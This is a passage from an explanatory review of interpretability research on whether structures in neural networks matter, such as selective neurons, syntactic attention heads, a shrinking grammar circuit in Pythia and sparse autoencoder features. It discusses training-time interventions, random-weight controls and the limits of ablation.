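Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism instead of building a new one. They are probably right that the model's method stayed the same, but the original heads account for only part of the improvement. Training on arithmetic raised the full model's accuracy by 16 percentage points, while the accuracy of the 72 heads alone rose by only 6 or 7. Searching from scratch for circuits in the two arithmetic models, the researchers found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads did the same kinds of work as the original ones.

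They also patched activations from the models fine-tuned on arithmetic into the original model on the same prompt. Patching the outputs of the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise the original model's performance to the level of the fine-tuned models. They could therefore locate the improvement without intermediate checkpoints from fine-tuning. The result also suggests that the models still represented objects in compatible ways.

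The evidence covers one task and three fine-tuned models, none of which got worse at the task. But fine-tuning can also weaken an ability, and in the study of context-awareness it weakened the use of information in the prompt. Prakash and colleagues compared the models only before and after fine-tuning, so their results can't rule out a temporary failure in between, like the one in Pythia.

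## Grammar, selective neurons and structures that may not matter

Wang and colleagues identified the heads in GPT-2's name circuit by testing what each one contributed to the answer. Researchers also single out structures for a weaker reason, that they are easy to interpret. A neuron that responds only to pictures of cats presumably helps a network recognise cats, and an attention head that links verbs to their objects presumably helps with grammar. To test such assumptions, researchers have trained networks while preventing these structures from forming.

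### Neurons that respond to one class of image

Many neurons in image classifiers respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the rest. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with a selectivity index:

(*m* − *r*) / (*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the neuron's average activation on the class that excites it most, and *r* is its average on all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.5, while one that responds only to cats scores 1.

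Earlier researchers had ablated selective neurons in trained networks, with conflicting results. Leavitt and Morcos point out that ablation can't show whether a network needed to learn selectivity, because it removes a neuron only after the network has developed with it. They therefore added a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the average selectivity of all layers except the output layer. Reversing the penalty's sign rewards selectivity instead.

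In a network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity reduced average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%, averaged over 20 random seeds. A stronger penalty reduced selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as with no penalty. Only even stronger penalties lowered accuracy. In a second network, trained on a different set of images, a penalty could reduce selectivity by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by roughly two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to about 25% in the worst case on Tiny ImageNet.

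Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had only shifted selectivity from single neurons to combinations of neurons. They searched for the most selective combinations and found that the penalty had made these less selective too.

### Selectivity in the first epoch

Why do networks learn so much selectivity if they can do with less? Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) tracked selectivity through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. Over the next few epochs it fell in the early and intermediate layers but stayed high in the last layers, which determine the predicted class.

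Ranadive and colleagues strongly penalized selectivity in the early and intermediate layers, starting at different points in training. Starting at the beginning clearly lowered accuracy, while starting at epoch 5 made almost no difference. Starting at epoch 1 was also nearly harmless, so the first epoch seems to be when selectivity matters. They conclude that the selective neurons in these layers of a trained network are vestigial, in Saphra's sense of the word.

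This is consistent with the earlier study, because a penalty as mild as the one that worked best for Leavitt and Morcos made little difference here, even when applied from the start of training. Early selectivity also seems to be helpful but not essential. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the strong penalty after the first few epochs, the network slowly recovered over 20 or more epochs. Some of the harm may have been unrelated to selectivity, since a strong penalty could disrupt a network that has just begun to learn. Testing an equally strong penalty on an unrelated property would help rule this out.

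Ranadive and colleagues suggest that selective neurons provide a crude shortcut early in training. In the first epochs, the network's early and late layers represent images in similar ways, so the late layers may simply pass on class signals from the early ones. The study did not establish this mechanism.

### Attention that follows grammar

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in a similar way in BERT, which fills in missing words. Some of BERT's attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. If the missing word is "nests", for example, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues measured this syntactic attention by how accurately they could reconstruct a sentence's grammatical links from where the heads attend.

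In all three of their training runs, syntactic attention appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep fall in the loss between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. It then levelled off while the loss kept falling, and the models' grammar suddenly improved. The grammar test checked whether a model scored the grammatical sentence in a pair higher than the ungrammatical one. The jumps also appeared in continuous measures, so they were not caused by pass-or-fail scoring.

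This order suggests that syntactic attention helps with grammar, but some other change could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore trained models with a modified loss:

usual loss + *λ* × (sum of *g* over all grammatically linked pairs of words)

For each pair, *g* is the largest share of attention that passes between the two words in any head. A positive *λ* suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. With *λ* at 0.001, a passage with 400 linked pairs and an average *g* of 0.5 would add 0.2 to the loss. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

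| Syntactic attention | Loss | Grammar test | Language tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 0.74 |

Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training worsened both BERT's loss and its grammar, so BERT benefits from learning it. Chen and colleagues call it necessary for grammatical ability, but that is too strong, because suppressing it only lowered the score from 74% to 67% on a test where guessing scores 50%. They acknowledge that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. Promoting syntactic attention lowered the loss early on, but the model ended up with by far the worst loss and no better grammar.

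Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty also discourages a model from using nearby words. This may cause some of the loss in grammatical ability. Penalising attention to unlinked words at the same distances would show how much.

Suppressing syntactic attention for only the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the loss. But Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps because it gave the lowest test loss at this point in training, which favours it in the comparison. The advantage was also no longer significant after longer training.

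The timing results are more informative. When syntactic attention was suppressed, the loss had a separate drop at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. When they stopped the suppression well before this drop, syntactic attention formed sooner and more strongly than usual. When they stopped it well afterwards, syntactic attention never rose sharply as it usually does. Stopping it during the drop produced the worst models. This competition would be hard to discover by ablating a normally trained BERT, because the competing strategy may never have fully developed there.

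### A grammatical circuit that shrinks

A structure can also matter for a time and then lose its role while the ability it supported remains. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, found this for subject-verb agreement in Pythia 1B and in ten runs of Pythia 410M with different seeds. The models had to continue "The guard near the doctors" with "is" and "The guards near the doctors" with "are", and a pair counted as correct only if the model got both right.

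Up to step 512, the models preferred singular verbs regardless of the subject, so all scored below 2%. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B scored 99.0% and the median 410M run 96.9%. Both scores were a few points lower at the end of training.

Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons active at the subject by their estimated contribution, then looked for the smallest top-ranked group that passed two tests. Ablating the group had to remove at least half of the model's preference for the right verb. Patching in its activations from the sentence with the other subject had to move the preference at least halfway to the other verb. The table gives the size of this group in six of the 11 runs:

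| Run | Step 2,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | 143,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 555 | 42 | 21 | 41 | 31 |
| 410M, seed 1 | 462 | 85 | 22 | 12 | 6 |
| 410M, seed 5 | 477 | 311 | 178 | 58 | 29 |
| 410M, seed 9 | 472 | 47 | 24 | 36 | 58 |
| 410M, seed 3 | 491 | 35 | 14 | 12 | 30 |
| 410M, seed 4 | 446 | 349 | 160 | 35 | 255 |

These numbers are estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only group sizes in powers of two and interpolated between them. Still, the groups shrank greatly after the models had learned the task. In the eight 410M runs that trained normally, the groups had 345 to 766 neurons at step 2,000 and 6 to 58 at the end. Most of the neurons in the smaller groups had also been in the larger ones.

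Seeds 3 and 4 each had a sudden rise in loss late in training, and their neuron groups changed almost completely. None of the 12 neurons in seed 3's group at step 50,000 was in its final group of 30. Seed 3 never got worse at agreement, though, so its answers alone would not have revealed the change.

The attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb also changed. Yao and colleagues scored each head by the lower of its results on the two tests. In Pythia 1B, head 7 in layer 15 fell from 49% at step 2,000 to 4% at the end of training. Over the same period, head 7 in layer 13 rose from almost nothing to 67%. Many of the same neurons worked with the first head early on and with the second later. The highest-scoring head changed in six of the ten 410M runs, in no consistent direction.

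Yao and colleagues assembled a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in the fully trained Pythia 1B. Replacing its activations with their averages reduced the preference for the right verb by 78%, from 3.48 to 0.76. The circuit worked almost as well on 80 sentences from Wikipedia but failed when an adverb came before the verb. They selected it partly by hand and don't claim that it is complete.

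They suggest that the large early circuit is a scaffold for the small later one, but they have no experiment to show it. Suppressing the early heads during training, as Chen and colleagues did with syntactic attention, would test this directly.

### Comparing a trained model with a random one

Researchers can also check whether a structure reflects anything the model learned by looking for it in a model with random weights. This takes less compute than retraining the model with a penalty, which takes a lot.

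Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Sparse autoencoders are auxiliary networks that find features in a model's activations, as Ge and colleagues' crosscoder does, but usually at a single checkpoint. To judge the features, researchers often have a language model describe the text that activates each one, then test whether a language model can use the description to tell which words activate the feature.

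Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on random versions of them. Some random versions were checkpoints from before training, and for others they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread. In many cases, especially in the larger models, features from random and trained models got similar scores. The scores fell to about chance only when they gave every word a new random vector each time it occurred.

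Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may produce understandable features because its input is already organised. Every occurrence of "cat" enters as the same vector, and random layers may preserve enough of that pattern for an autoencoder to find a "cat" feature. Features in the random models did tend to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. So a high score doesn't show that a feature was learned, but the range of tokens it responds to can give some indication.

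In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They also scored 0.73, against 0.72, when the researchers used their features to edit the model's output, so a causal test on the finished model did not distinguish them either. But one of the three versions let each feature's direction move up to 37° from its random starting point. That leaves considerable room for learning, so its good scores are weaker evidence than those of a completely fixed autoencoder would be.

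Neither control needs a training history. Random weights are easy to generate for any finished model whose architecture is public. A structure that appears only in the trained model must come from training, but it could still be a useless side effect.

### Comparing many seeds

Another control is to compare many models that differ only in their random seed. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that if a structure and a behaviour vary together across many such runs, they are probably linked, and that this supports a much stronger claim than studying one finished model. As an example, Biderman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Li and coauthors that linked clusters of runs, like those among the text classifiers Saphra studied, to different internal mechanisms.

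The comparison uses only finished models, and it takes little compute if someone has already trained and released them, as with the Pythia 410M seeds. It only shows a correlation, so a common cause remains possible.

It is also possible to make the opposite error and dismiss a structure that matters. Chen and colleagues found no correlation across seeds between BERT's syntactic attention and its abilities, although suppressing that attention harmed the model. The likely reason is that every ordinary run had enough of it. Suppose that grammar suffers only when syntactic attention scores below 30%, and that all the runs score between 40% and 50%. The differences between runs would then have no effect on grammar, even though removing syntactic attention would. When syntactic attention was promoted, grammar began to improve before the attention had finished rising, which also suggests that a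 certain amount is enough.

### What ablation gets right

Defenders of final-model analysis can reply that careful ablation also reveals unused structures, and that it had led researchers to largely the right conclusion in both cases where others later intervened in training. In 2018, Morcos and coauthors found that removing selective neurons from trained image classifiers did little harm. Ranadive and colleagues confirmed this for the early and intermediate layers of their own trained network, where removing the most selective neurons first did less damage than removing neurons in random order, but in the last layers it did more. For grammar, Voita and coauthors found in 2019 that removing specialised heads hurt a trained model more than removing other heads.

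Researchers have to do the ablation carefully, and not only because of backup pathways. Zhou and coauthors found in 2018 that removing selective neurons could make a network worse at some classes and better at others without changing its overall accuracy.

Intervening during training can show whether a network has to learn a structure, whether it would do better without it, and when in training it matters. But the intervention produces a different network. Leavitt and Morcos showed that a network can learn to classify images with much less selectivity, which doesn't prove that an ordinary network makes no use of its selective neurons. Saphra suggests that selectivity may be vestigial, citing the improvement from suppressing it, but supporting that claim also requires ablating networks that were trained normally.

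Ranadive and colleagues removed selective neurons at successive epochs and also trained networks in which these neurons could not develop normally. Removing selective neurons from the early and intermediate layers did the most harm near the start of training, but even then, removing random neurons did more. Ablation alone, at any checkpoint, would therefore not have singled out the selective neurons as important. The evidence that they matter in the first epoch comes mainly from the training experiments.
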